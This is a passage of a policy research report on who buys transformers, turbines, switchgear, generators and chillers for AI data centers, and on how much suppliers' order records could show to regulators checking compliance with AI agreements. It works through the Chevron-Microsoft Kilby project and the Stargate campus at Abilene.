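# Who the Power Equipment Is For: Utilities, Contractors and Developers as Buyers for AI Data Centers

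## What is bought for an AI data center, and why ask suppliers whom it is for?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses thousands of specialized chips for training and running AI models. Before the chips can run, someone has to buy heavy electrical and cooling equipment: transformers and switchgear to bring electricity in, turbines and generators to make it on site, and chillers to remove heat. The buyer may be the company that will use the computers, but it may also be an electric utility, a construction firm, or a legal entity set up to own a single project.

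This interests researchers who study how governments could check compliance with rules on AI, because even an undeclared large computing site needs transformers, and a manufacturer's order book might reveal the site. That depends on what the manufacturer knows about why the buyer wants the equipment, and on whether anyone has a duty to find out.

### The equipment

Electricity travels long distances at very high voltage, and a large power transformer lowers the voltage so that a site can distribute the power. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Yury Dvorkin, lead author of a Johns Hopkins University study of the transformer shortage, says that without a transformer, a data center or power plant can be built but nobody can connect it to the grid.

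Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts here. Hitachi Energy's planned factory in Mississippi will make units of 10 to 160 MVA, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*, and that range is a fair guide to size. Researchers often use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a standard unit of comparison for computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. One transformer from the top of Hitachi's range could therefore supply 100,000 H100s, not counting the spare that a careful designer would add. Smaller transformers, in steel cabinets on concrete pads, then lower the voltage again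 close to the building.

Switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that routes power around the site and cuts off a faulty section before it damages the rest. Data centers buy a lot of medium-voltage switchgear (a few thousand to about 35,000 volts), which comes in rows of cabinets.

Gas turbines make electricity from natural gas. A site needs them, or a power company buys them to serve the site, when the grid cannot deliver enough power soon enough. They range from about 30 megawatts to more than 400 for the largest single machines. A turbine at a power plant also needs its own generator step-up transformer, which raises the voltage for transmission. Backup generators, which are a separate purchase, are diesel engines, typically of two or three megawatts each, that stand idle until the main supply fails. A 100-megawatt site may have dozens of them.

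Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Chillers cool the water or air that carries the heat away, so their size depends on the electrical load. Koopmanschap and Barten write that at about one megawatt, designers use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a pad, each rated at a few hundred tons of cooling (300 tons removes roughly a megawatt of heat). They say cooling towers become economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

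The usual figures for how long buyers wait come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, whose *Making the connection* (2025) gives averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025. Power Magazine reported that generator step-up units averaged 144 weeks in the same survey. Articles from 2026 still repeat the 128-week figure, although it dates from 2025. It is also an average, and the biggest transformers can take longer. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for these, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom. pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC for a wait of up to four years.

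The Next Web also describes switchgear as effectively sold out through 2028 at some suppliers. That can be consistent with the 44-week average, which covers many products and dates from a year earlier, but a buyer with a large order should not count on getting switchgear that quickly. For gas turbines, the backlog of orders is the best guide to delivery times. GE Vernova, one of the main makers, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026, Mitsubishi's order book stretched about five years, and manufacturers had sold some models into the next decade. Wood Mackenzie's survey covers grid equipment, so delivery times for backup generators and chillers have to come from manufacturers' quotes.

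Data centers are a major cause of the queue. They could account for up to two-thirds of the coming transformer gap, according to the Johns Hopkins study reported in Tuddenham (2026), *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Dvorkin told Trapnell that utilities now have to outbid data center developers who can pay extra for speed. A factory may therefore receive orders for much the same transformer from a utility and a developer, and both orders may end up powering data centers.

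### The companies around one site

The supplier makes or distributes the equipment. The utility delivers electricity to the area and often owns the substation where the largest transformers stand. An engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor designs and builds a facility for an owner and buys its equipment. A developer secures land, permits and power for a site, then builds, leases or sells it. The developer commonly sets up a project company, a separate legal entity that holds that one project's assets, contracts and debt.

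Once the site is running, an operator manages the building day to day. A tenant leases space or capacity in it. A cloud customer rents computing time over the internet without leasing space. The hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large cloud and AI data centers, can fill several of these roles, and which ones they fill can vary by site.

An invented example shows why the phrase "end user" can be ambiguous. Suppose a manufacturer sells a 100 MVA transformer to an EPC contractor called Marlow, which installs it in a new substation and then hands the substation over to the local utility. The substation serves a data center that belongs to Site 12 LLC, a developer's project company. Another firm operates the building. A cloud company leases all of it, fills it with chips and rents most of them to an AI laboratory, which trains a model on them.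 The utility, Site 12 LLC, the operator, the cloud company and the AI laboratory could each be called the transformer's end user.

| Company | Why someone might call it the end user |
|---|---|
| Utility | It owns the transformer and runs it |
| Site 12 LLC | It owns the data center and pays the electricity bill |
| Operator | It manages the building that draws the power |
| Cloud company (tenant) | It owns the chips |
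| AI laboratory (cloud customer) | It decides what the chips compute |

Who counts as the end user depends on why someone is asking. It is the utility for a warranty claim, Site 12 LLC for an unpaid electricity bill, and the laboratory for a search for undeclared AI work. The laboratory is the compute end user, the party that decides what the computers at a site are for. Marlow is not an end user in any of these senses, but it is the buyer of record, the company named as purchaser on the order. The manufacturer could therefore keep perfect records that never mention the laboratory.

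Sometimes a supplier can't record a compute end user because there isn't one yet. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines from GE Vernova roughly two years before it signed the twenty-year agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. If asked when the order was placed which computers the turbines were for, GE Vernova might have truthfully answered that nobody knew.

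### Why supplier records are attractive, and where they run out

One reason to ask suppliers is that they may learn of a big site early. Global Data Center Hub estimates that a data center takes about two years to build, which is less than the average wait for a power transformer. Buyers may therefore order transformers before construction starts, well before satellite images could show any work on the site.

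A government could also question the main makers of large gas turbines quickly, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate that market. Transformer manufacturing is more scattered, and much of it is abroad. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reported in August 2025 a Wood Mackenzie estimate that imports would supply 80% of large high-voltage transformers in the United States that year and half of the smaller ones. An imported transformer leaves a customs record as well as a sales record, but the factory with the most information about the order is in another country.

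Large transformers are also easy to track, because manufacturers build them to order, give each a serial number and send it by special transport to a particular place. Equipment records could therefore supply locations, which chip records often lack. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for just 15% of the chips. So a chip's owner is often easier to establish than its location. The reverse should be true of a transformer, since the delivery address is certain but it may be unclear who will compute there. This is an inference that no one appears to have tested on real order books, but it is the best argument for questioning equipment suppliers.

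None of this equipment is specific to AI. A steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with individual sites as large as 500 megawatts. Cooling equipment is somewhat more distinctive, at least for the largest AI sites. Among US commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters, 43% have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, while a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square meters. An order for a bank of cooling towers on so small a plot is unusual enough that a salesperson should ask about it. A site with a tenth of that computing power would need the kind of chiller that hotels and supermarkets buy, and one with a hundredth would fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air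 conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out those figures for satellites and inspectors, but the figures apply just as well to suppliers' sales records. Somewhere below 10 megawatts, an AI site's orders stop looking unusual. This is a serious limit, because a state could split up a large project to hide it. Scher and Thiergart consider a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters in different places, linked by a network, might together do the same work as one very large site without any of them needing unusual equipment.

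Order books are also an unreliable guide to how many data centers will be built. Utilities now pay for slot reservations, which are claims on future factory capacity, long before anyone approves the project, The Next Web reports, and analysts suspect that some buyers book the same capacity with several manufacturers at once. A regulator who treated every reservation as a future data center would therefore count many that do not exist. Suppliers can sort their sales by market. Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, reported 80% growth in data center purchases since 2025, according to *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026). But that figure covers a whole market segment and does not identify which AI laboratories the equipment is for.

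### What the verification literature makes of suppliers

The most direct treatment of asking suppliers is a short entry in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out six main layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs, and 15 supplementary mechanisms, one of which is "Information from data center suppliers." The idea is that suppliers' public statements, and documents they disclose privately, could help reveal hidden sites, since data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. Baker and colleagues class all 15 mechanisms as supplementary because they find them either highly limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention, even when implemented well.

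Supplier records alone could not support a treaty between rivals. But Baker and colleagues point out that evading a weak mechanism can expose the violator to a stronger one. In their example, a state builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, and must then hire one of the few firms with the experience, whose staff may reveal the project. A buyer who avoids the established transformer makers, or has to lie to them, could face a similar risk.

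Other proposals would reach suppliers indirectly, through sales, customs, financial or electricity records. The fullest plan for sales records is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would collect several years of records from chip makers and distributors and from server and rack vendors such as Dell and Supermicro, but not from makers of transformers, turbines or chillers. The closest it comes to covering them is a proposal to interview people who work on data centers, including heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors.

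Wasil, Reed and colleagues had earlier proposed using customs and financial records in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They suggested watching imports of critical hardware for surges that declared sites could not explain, and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They noted that making chips domestically or using older ones could evade the import checks, and that buying through shell corporations could evade the bank checks. Scher and Thiergart widen the financial search to "other data center components," which would seem to include electrical equipment, but they do not say which components or whose records.

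Electricity use gets more attention than the equipment that delivers it. Wasil and colleagues suggested estimating a site's computing from its power draw, and warned that an evader could disguise the draw or put the data center inside a power plant. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no rating below that. Below about the same size, the power equipment is also ordinary.

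In an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers," Scher and Thiergart explain why transformers and chillers get so little attention. States can hide small sites, most data centers have no AI chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. These reasons are persuasive for the case they consider, a government determined to cheat. But they allow that a focus on data centers may be enough in less adversarial situations, such as domestic regulation. A duty on companies to know whom they are supplying would be domestic regulation. The idea has not caught on, though. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals, including those of Baker, Wasil, Scher and their co-authors, and had no category for suppliers of power or cooling equipment. Two of the eight would impose a know-your-customer duty, which legally requires a seller to identify its customer and assess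 the risk, and in both the duty falls on companies that sell computing.

It is unclear whether any law already requires equipment suppliers to report AI-related orders. Baker and colleagues say supplier disclosure could help, but they don't describe it as an existing practice. The closest rule that Scher and Thiergart mention is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies with very large computing clusters to report them. The order did not cover the firms that sold those companies their switchgear, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A state utility code or another country's law might still require suppliers to report such orders, and only a search of each jurisdiction would rule that out.

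None of these authors settles who counts as the customer when an intermediary buys. Scher and colleagues want sales records to show which entities purchased the chips. Similar records for the transformer in the example would name Marlow. Wasil and colleagues worry about shell corporations, which conceal their owners on purpose, but Marlow is a real company that openly buys transformers for other people as its business. An investigator who looked into Marlow's ownership would learn the names of its shareholders and nothing about the laboratory.

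## Who signs the purchase orders?

Marlow, the contractor in the invented example, matters to a regulator only if cases like it are common. People usually assume that they are, and that utilities buy the transformers, power companies buy the turbines, contractors buy most of the rest, and data center operators rarely order equipment themselves. This was nearly true of gas turbines in 2024. It has since become less true of turbines and grid equipment, especially in the United States, although power companies still buy most of the turbines. There is little published evidence on whether it holds for backup generators and cooling plant.

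Most of the evidence comes from what manufacturers tell their investors. It should be reliable on total orders, because a listed company that misstates them can expect lawsuits. It is less reliable on who the customers are, because executives choose the customer categories and seldom define them.

### Gas turbines

The most detailed figures come from GE Vernova (2026), which reported on its April 2026 earnings call that it had 100 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract with almost 90 customers in 24 countries. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said about 80% of those gigawatts were with traditional customers and the other 20% were "explicitly supporting data centers." In July the company gave the same split for 116 gigawatts and about 100 customers.

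Press reports have turned this into a share of customers. Utility Dive (2026) wrote in July that about 80% of the customers were traditional ones like utilities and 20% were data center customers. *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж* (2026), a Russian ServerNews article relaying Datacenter Dynamics, covered the company's next quarterly update in a similar way, describing 20% of about 100 turbine buyers as data center operators. Strazik's July wording allows this reading, since he mentioned the customers and the percentages together. But he introduced the sentence as a description of gigawatts, and in April he had plainly been splitting gigawatts. A fifth of 100 customers would be 20 companies, whereas a fifth of 116 gigawatts is about 23 gigawatts, which any number of companies might have ordered.

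It is also unclear which gigawatts count toward the 20%. Later in the April call, Strazik told an analyst that the same 20% was "direct to the data centers." The two descriptions would not both fit a case like Chevron's, where an energy company orders turbines and a technology company buys the electricity. Once Microsoft had signed, those turbines were explicitly supporting data centers, but Microsoft had not ordered them.

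Other GE Vernova figures have different bases. Strazik told Bloomberg in January 2026 that Big Tech could make up 25% of the customer base that year, after 10% in 2025 and a negligible share in 2024, according to Energy Central's *AI Boom Shifts the Mix of GE Vernova's Customers, CEO Says* (2026). He may have meant the share of customers, gigawatts or order value, so the later 20% does not show that his forecast was wrong. Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) reported that he had said a month earlier that data centers would account for about a third of the company's gas-power transactions in the United States. An American regulator should expect this higher share, which is compatible with a fifth worldwide because GE Vernova also sells turbines in countries such as Vietnam, Mexico and Brazil.

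Siemens Energy had 80 gigawatts of gas turbine commitments in February 2026 and tied 22 of them to data centers, according to Power Magazine's *Full Throttle*. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, called this a quarter (it is 27.5%). "Tied to" seems to describe what the turbines are for. So does a June remark by Tobias Hang, the head of investor relations, who described a "base market" of 70 to 80 gigawatts with data center demand on top, according to S&P Global. Neither remark makes clear how the company classifies a utility that buys a turbine mainly to serve data centers. In November, Siemens Energy executives told analysts that the US midterm elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders by data centers, and stressed that other industries were buying too, according to Penrod (2026) in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

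Baker Hughes, which makes smaller turbines, took $2.5 billion of power systems orders in 2025 and linked $1 billion of them, or 40%, directly to data centers. That share is measured by value, though, and covers a different range of machines.

A made-up order book shows how far apart these measures can be.

| Buyer | Gigawatts ordered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Utility A | 4 | Replacing a coal plant |
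| Utility B | 3 | Serving new data centers in its area |
| On-site power firm | 2 | Supplying one AI campus |
| Hyperscaler | 1 | Supplying its own data center |

One customer in four (25%) runs data centers, and it ordered 10% of the capacity. With the on-site power firm included, 30% of the capacity is for a particular data center. If Utility B is also included, 60% will serve data centers. An executive could truthfully give investors any of these numbers as the data center share.

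Utility B has real counterparts. Power Magazine reports that NextEra Energy, which owns a large Florida utility, expects to develop 15 to 30 gigawatts of generation for US data centers by 2035. Xcel Energy, a utility group that is securing turbines years ahead, has a $60 billion investment plan, and growth in demand from AI and data centers accounts for almost all of the increase behind it. GE Vernova would presumably class both as traditional customers. Its 20% is therefore best read as the minimum share of its turbine capacity that will serve data centers, and the maximum share that data center companies are buying themselves. This holds whichever of Strazik's two descriptions is correct.

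Even the ceiling is well above "rarely," and some of the buyers are the largest technology companies. Strazik said in April that customers, including hyperscalers, had signed many contracts for 2030 delivery in the previous three months. All these percentages still call for some caution, because 63 of the 116 gigawatts under contract in July were slot reservations. If utilities and data center companies convert their reservations into firm orders at different rates, the mix of turbines GE Vernova ships will differ from the mix under contract.

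### Power companies that buy for data centers

Between the utility and the hyperscaler are several kinds of company that buy power equipment in their own name because data centers need electricity.

The older kind is the merchant generator, which owns power plants and sells their output on the market or under contract, without a utility's captive customers. Power Magazine describes merchant generators as building speculative capacity, so at least some of them must order equipment before they know who will buy the electricity. One of them, NRG Energy, is developing more than 5 gigawatts of gas plants aimed at data center demand, in a joint venture with the turbine maker GE Vernova and the construction firm Kiewit. As a partner, GE Vernova ought to learn more about the electricity customers than an ordinary supplier would.

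Merchant generators also grow by buying existing plants. Vistra acquired 2.6 gigawatts of gas plants in 2025 and agreed to add another 5.5 by buying Cogentrix. If Vistra sells electricity from these plants to a data center, no manufacturer receives a new turbine order, because whoever built the plants ordered the turbines at the time.

On-site power firms are newer to this market. They put generating equipment beside a data center, on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and either sell the electricity or lease out the plant. Either way, the firm may order the equipment itself. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes' Attention on Data Centers* (2026) reports that Twenty20 Energy, a power-generation company, ordered ten turbines from Baker Hughes, enough for up to 250 megawatts, and designated the first deliveries for its data center projects in Georgia and Texas. Baker Hughes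 therefore knows what the order is for, even though the buyer is a power company.

Atlas Energy Solutions has an $840 million framework agreement with Caterpillar for about 1.4 gigawatts of on-site generation through 2029. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so Caterpillar may not learn where all the equipment is going until Atlas asks for delivery.

The longest chain of contracts in Power Magazine's examples begins with Babcock & Wilcox, an old boiler maker. It has a $2.4 billion contract with Base Electron to design and build 1.2 gigawatts of gas-fired boilers and steam turbines, which Base Electron will use to power Applied Digital's AI campuses. Applied Digital is a developer that leases data centers to other companies, and those tenants may be renting their chips to someone else.

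None of the sellers in these three deals is GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi. If one of those companies supplied components to a seller, its records might list only that seller as the customer. A government that asked only the main makers of large gas turbines about their direct customers could therefore have missed more than 2.8 gigawatts of generation, enough to power roughly two million H100s based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of power use. Long queues for the largest machines also give buyers a reason to look for smaller turbines, engines and even boilers, so a government would have more suppliers to question.

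A turbine maker's customer can also be another manufacturer. In September 2026 Siemens Energy agreed to supply 119 small turbine cores to Dynamis Power Solutions, which will build them into mobile power units for uses that include data centers. *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026) gives the total capacity as more than 1.7 gigawatts, or about 14 megawatts per core. Siemens Energy can record Dynamis as its customer, but the units will go to Dynamis's customers, who may later move them far more easily than they could move a large transformer.

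Technology companies may end up buying more of their own generation. Seven hyperscalers have signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which they will "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and pay for the related grid upgrades. A hyperscaler that builds a plant may well order the turbines, but it can also keep the pledge by buying the output of somebody else's plant, in which case it may not appear in the turbine maker's records.

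### Transformers and switchgear

Who buys a high-voltage transformer depends largely on who will own the substation. If the utility will own it, the utility usually orders the transformer, often from a manufacturer with which it already has a supply agreement. Some very large customers take electricity at transmission voltage and own the substation themselves. In that case, the data center's owner, its developer or their contractor orders the transformer.

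Direct buying of this equipment has grown faster than the turbine percentages suggest. *AI juices business for GE spinoff* (Storrow, 2025) reports that GE Vernova's electrification division, which sells transformers, switchgear and complete substations, took $600 million of orders from technology companies in 2024 and $900 million in the first nine months of 2025. The total for 2025 was over $2 billion (GE Vernova, *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook*, 2026), so more than half of the year's orders came in the last three months. GE Vernova told investors in July that it took another $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.7 billion in the second. The division's first-quarter orders from all customers were about $7.1 billion, so data centers accounted for roughly a third.

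These figures are a better guide to who signs than the turbine figures. GE Vernova described the 2025 orders as "signed directly for data centers," and in April Strazik spoke of data centers as a customer type. He also said that most of the first-quarter orders were for substation equipment outside the data center building. So data center companies are now buying a good deal of the high-voltage equipment that people tend to assume utilities buy. However, the figures come from one manufacturer and don't distinguish hyperscalers from developers that will lease out the site.

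Part of the increase could come from GE Vernova's acquisition of Prolec GE, a transformer maker whose products include the distribution transformers that data centers use. GE Vernova took full ownership in February 2026, and Prolec's revenue over the next two months was just under $500 million. The acquisition therefore explains only a small part of the $2.4 billion, unless Prolec's new orders were far larger than its revenue or were overwhelmingly for data centers.

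Siemens Energy has also been winning more orders for transformers and circuit breakers, but Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Boosts Outlook on Turbine, Data Center Demand* says only that the equipment is for use in data centers, without specifying who is buying it.

There is less evidence about who buys medium-voltage switchgear. GE Vernova includes switchgear in its electrification orders but gives no separate data center figure for it. Hubbell's data center sales growth is for a market segment, which could include sales to contractors. A data center needs switchgear on its own site no matter who owns the substation, so a utility is less likely to buy the switchgear than the main transformer. The other possible buyers are the owner, the developer and the contractor, and published figures do not show how orders are divided among them.

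Hyperscalers deal directly with manufacturers over newer kinds of equipment. The ServerNews article says an unnamed hyperscaler signed GE Vernova's first agreement for a medium-voltage uninterruptible power supply, which carries the load through a brief outage. A second hyperscaler ordered a 6-megawatt solid-state transformer, which uses power electronics to convert the voltage. GE Vernova had earlier planned for a hyperscaler to test its solid-state transformer for six months before any larger order. A customer that tests a product this closely is unlikely to leave the purchase to a contractor.

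### When the owner buys and the contractor installs

Construction contracts specify who supplies each piece of equipment and who installs it. Traditionally, the contractor does both. It chooses a manufacturer whose equipment meets the specification, signs the purchase order and includes the cost in its price. For owner-furnished, contractor-installed equipment, the owner instead orders from the manufacturer and pays the deposit. The contractor receives the equipment at the site, installs it and connects it.

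An owner has several reasons to buy equipment directly when it is scarce. It can join the queue for a transformer before it has hired a contractor. It can place one order for several sites and send each unit to whichever site is ready first. It also avoids the contractor's markup. But the owner takes on the risk of late delivery, which the contractor used to carry. If the transformer is late, the contractor can charge the owner for crews who have nothing to install.

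Power Magazine finds that owners of gas power plants increasingly buy long-lead items directly, sometimes before they have permits. They used to leave these items, such as transformers, switchgear and heat recovery steam generators (boilers that run on a turbine's exhaust heat), to their EPC contractors. Contractors used to quote a lump sum for a finished plant, but owners now often agree on a target price, pay a fixed fee and share any savings. An owner can hardly share savings without seeing the costs, so the owner probably knows which manufacturer has the order even when the contractor does the buying.

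The owners in that account are power companies and others who build gas plants. Data center developers face the same queues for transformers and switchgear, so they have probably reacted similarly. GE Vernova's direct orders are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a hyperscaler that builds more sites will order more equipment even if its purchasing habits stay the same.

In the earlier example, owner-furnished purchasing would put Site 12 LLC's name on the transformer order, and Marlow would only install the transformer. This would help a regulator, who could trace the ownership of Site 12 LLC to the developer. But the "owner" in a construction contract is the company that commissioned the work, here Site 12 LLC, so the manufacturer would still have no record of the laboratory.

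The buyer named on an order can also change. An owner that orders early may later assign the order to its contractor to make one company responsible for delivery and installation. A developer may sell the whole project, including its place in the factory's queue. A regulator tracking who bought a transformer would have to ask for the buyer's name both at deposit and at delivery.

### Backup generators and cooling plant

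The figures that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy give investors don't cover diesel generators or chillers, and there seems to be no comparable breakdown by buyer for either product. The account below is an inference from how these products are usually sold.

The big makers of diesel generators, such as Caterpillar and Cummins, sell largely through dealers and distributors, who may in turn sell to the data center's owner or an electrical contractor. A hyperscaler that builds the same design many times has good reason to buy generators in bulk and supply them to its contractors. A developer with a single building has less reason to do this and may well leave the purchase to the contractor.

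Chillers are probably bought in a similar way, with a mechanical contractor in place of the electrical contractor. But the choice of cooling depends on the chips and how densely the tenant packs them, so whoever orders the chillers, unlike whoever orders the main transformer, may need to know something about the computers.

The same generator may also serve as main supply at first and as backup later. Utility Dive (2025) reported that Strazik expects small gas units to replace some diesel generators as backup for data centers. A unit that an on-site power firm installs as the main supply today could become the backup once a grid connection or a larger turbine arrives. In that case, the data center's owner would never have ordered a backup generator.

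| Equipment | Usual buyers | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Utilities, for substations they will own; data center owners, developers or EPC contractors, for private substations | Fair. One large manufacturer reports fast growth in direct orders, but for substation equipment as a whole |
| Large gas turbines | Utilities and other power companies, with hyperscalers a growing minority | Good for the broad pattern, poor for exact shares |
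| Smaller turbines and other on-site generation | On-site power firms, companies that package turbines into mobile units, and some data center companies | Fair. There are several named contracts but no totals by type of buyer |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Data center owners, developers and contractors | Weak. Manufacturers report it together with other equipment or by market segment |
| Backup generators | Data center owners or electrical contractors, often through a dealer | Weak. Inferred from how manufacturers sell them |
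| Cooling plant | Data center owners or mechanical contractors | Weak. Inferred from ordinary construction practice |

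## How much can a supplier see of who will run the computers?

A manufacturer usually knows more about a sale than the name of the buyer of record. It may know that the equipment is for a data center and which site it will go to, and sometimes it knows who will use the computers there. Anyone searching for undeclared AI work wants the user's name, but most documents in an ordinary sale show only the purpose or the site.

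Enough is public about two projects in Texas to estimate roughly when suppliers could have learned each of these things. The manufacturers' files are private, so the estimate relies on what the buyers had settled by a given date.

### Kilby: turbines first, tenant last

Project Kilby is a gas-fired power plant that Chevron plans to build near Pecos, in west Texas, to supply 2.67 gigawatts to a Microsoft data center beside it. Chevron's partner is Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1. The plant will run without a grid connection until about 2030, so until then all of its electricity will go to Microsoft.

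Engine No. 1 secured about 4 gigawatts of gas turbines, along with transformers and breakers, before it had a site, a tenant or Chevron as a partner. Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) quotes Joulent's chief financial officer, Brian Boland, on the timing, which was some time in the three years before June 2026.

Engine No. 1 (2025), Chevron and GE Vernova announced the turbine reservation in a joint press release on January 28, 2025. The reservation covered seven of GE Vernova's large 7HA turbines, for plants that would serve data centers in the Southeast, Midwest and West. The partners had yet to select sites, Fortune (2025) reported. Three days after the announcement, Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, told analysts that the company was working on site selection and talking to potential customers, according to JPT. In March he was still listing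 his criteria for a site, such as access to gas and carbon storage, and he said the hyperscalers in the talks were in an "arms race" with their competitors, S&P Global (2025) reported.

GE Vernova knew by January 2025 that the turbines were for data centers, since its chief executive appeared in the press release. Neither Engine No. 1 nor Chevron could have told it which data center. No user had signed when Engine No. 1 reserved the turbines, and nothing published suggests that Engine No. 1 had a particular user in mind.

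On November 10, the Texas comptroller posted a tax break application from Energy Forge One LLC, Chevron's project company. Two days later, Chevron announced that it had chosen West Texas and was in exclusive talks with the data center's end user, which it did not name, according to Insurance Journal (2025). ENR noted that Chevron did not give a specific site either. But the title of the comptroller's web page, *J0022, Pecos-Barstow-Toyah ISD, Energy Forge One LLC*, includes the local school district, so a supplier who looked there could have narrowed the location to that district.

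Even that was not quite certain, because Energy Forge One's application described the site as one of six under consideration across the United States, according to a WIRED story that Grist republished. Nathan Jensen, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told WIRED that companies routinely make such claims when they want a tax break.

Microsoft's name became public the following spring. Blum (2026), in *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal on powering West Texas AI data*, reported on April 1 that Microsoft and Chevron had an exclusivity agreement, after Chevron had negotiated with potential hyperscaler clients for months. The two companies signed a definitive contract in June. Under it, Energy Forge One will sell Microsoft electricity for 20 years, according to Chevron (2026).

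| Date | What the buyers had settled | The most GE Vernova could have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Engine No. 1 wanted turbines | An investment firm as buyer, and perhaps that it had data centers in mind |
| January 2025 | Chevron had joined, and the turbines would serve data centers | Data centers, somewhere in three large regions |
| November 2025 | Chevron had chosen West Texas and was in exclusive talks with one end user | A probable site near Pecos, and the user's name only if Chevron shared it in confidence |
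| April 2026 | Microsoft had agreed to exclusive talks | Microsoft as the probable user |
| June 2026 | Microsoft had signed for 20 years | Microsoft as the power customer and data center operator |

Almost 17 months passed between the public announcement of the turbines and the contract with Microsoft, and the turbines had been reserved even earlier. In June, the project still awaited a final investment decision, which Chevron's investor slides, *Second quarter 2026 earnings call* (2026), put later in the year.

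Kilby's large turbines are very probably the ones in the 2025 reservation, though no source matches serial numbers. *Chevron to Fuel Massive Microsoft West Texas Data Center With Natural Gas* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Chevron told the state it had ordered seven GE Vernova turbines for its data center plan and would use five of them in West Texas. By July 2026, all seven seem to have been intended for West Texas, since RBN Energy (2026) describes a plan for 12 smaller turbines followed by seven larger ones.

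The turbines' combined capacity would also almost exactly match what Microsoft has contracted for. Figures in Global Energy Monitor's *Kilby power plant* work out at 330 megawatts for a large turbine running on its own and about 31 for each of 12 smaller ones, so seven large and 12 small turbines would make 2.68 gigawatts. Chevron may have bought more since, because *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026) refers to "at least seven" large turbines.

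The buyer of record is harder to identify. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered the turbines, whereas Boland credits Engine No. 1 with the order. Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new energies business, told Blum in August 2026 that "we" had reserved equipment a year and a half earlier, about when the partnership became public. All three could be right if Engine No. 1 made the reservation and Chevron or Energy Forge One later took it over. In that case, GE Vernova would have dealt with two or three successive customers before any of them had a tenant.

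Kilby is also a case where the supplier was well placed to know, because GE Vernova was a partner in the plan and helped announce it. A company that sold Engine No. 1 a few high-voltage breakers might have learned much less. Suppliers that joined later probably learned more. The January 2025 announcement doesn't mention Solar Turbines, the Caterpillar subsidiary that will make Kilby's smaller machines. If Chevron ordered those machines after choosing the site, Solar Turbines could have known the location from the start.

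Even the best possible file at GE Vernova would identify no user beyond Microsoft. Chevron describes the data center as "Microsoft-operated," but Microsoft rents computing to other companies, including AI laboratories. If one of them takes over a large part of the site to train a model, it becomes the compute end user for that part, and nobody has any reason to tell GE Vernova.

### Abilene: a longer chain

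The campus at Abilene, also in Texas, is the flagship of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. By most accounts, Lancium controls the land and its power connection, and Crusoe develops and builds the data centers. The investment firm Blue Owl provided much of the money. Oracle leases the buildings and OpenAI uses the computers. The arrangement resembles the invented example of Site 12 LLC, with Oracle as the cloud company and OpenAI as the laboratory.

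Outsiders have traced the purchase of backup generators further than any other. Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate's Permits* describes a state permit for a "Longhorn Data Center" with 62 emergency generators, 34 from Caterpillar and 28 with engines from Baudouin, a French brand owned by the Chinese group Weichai. The permit lists Abilene DC 1, LLC as the company responsible for the generators, not OpenAI or Oracle.

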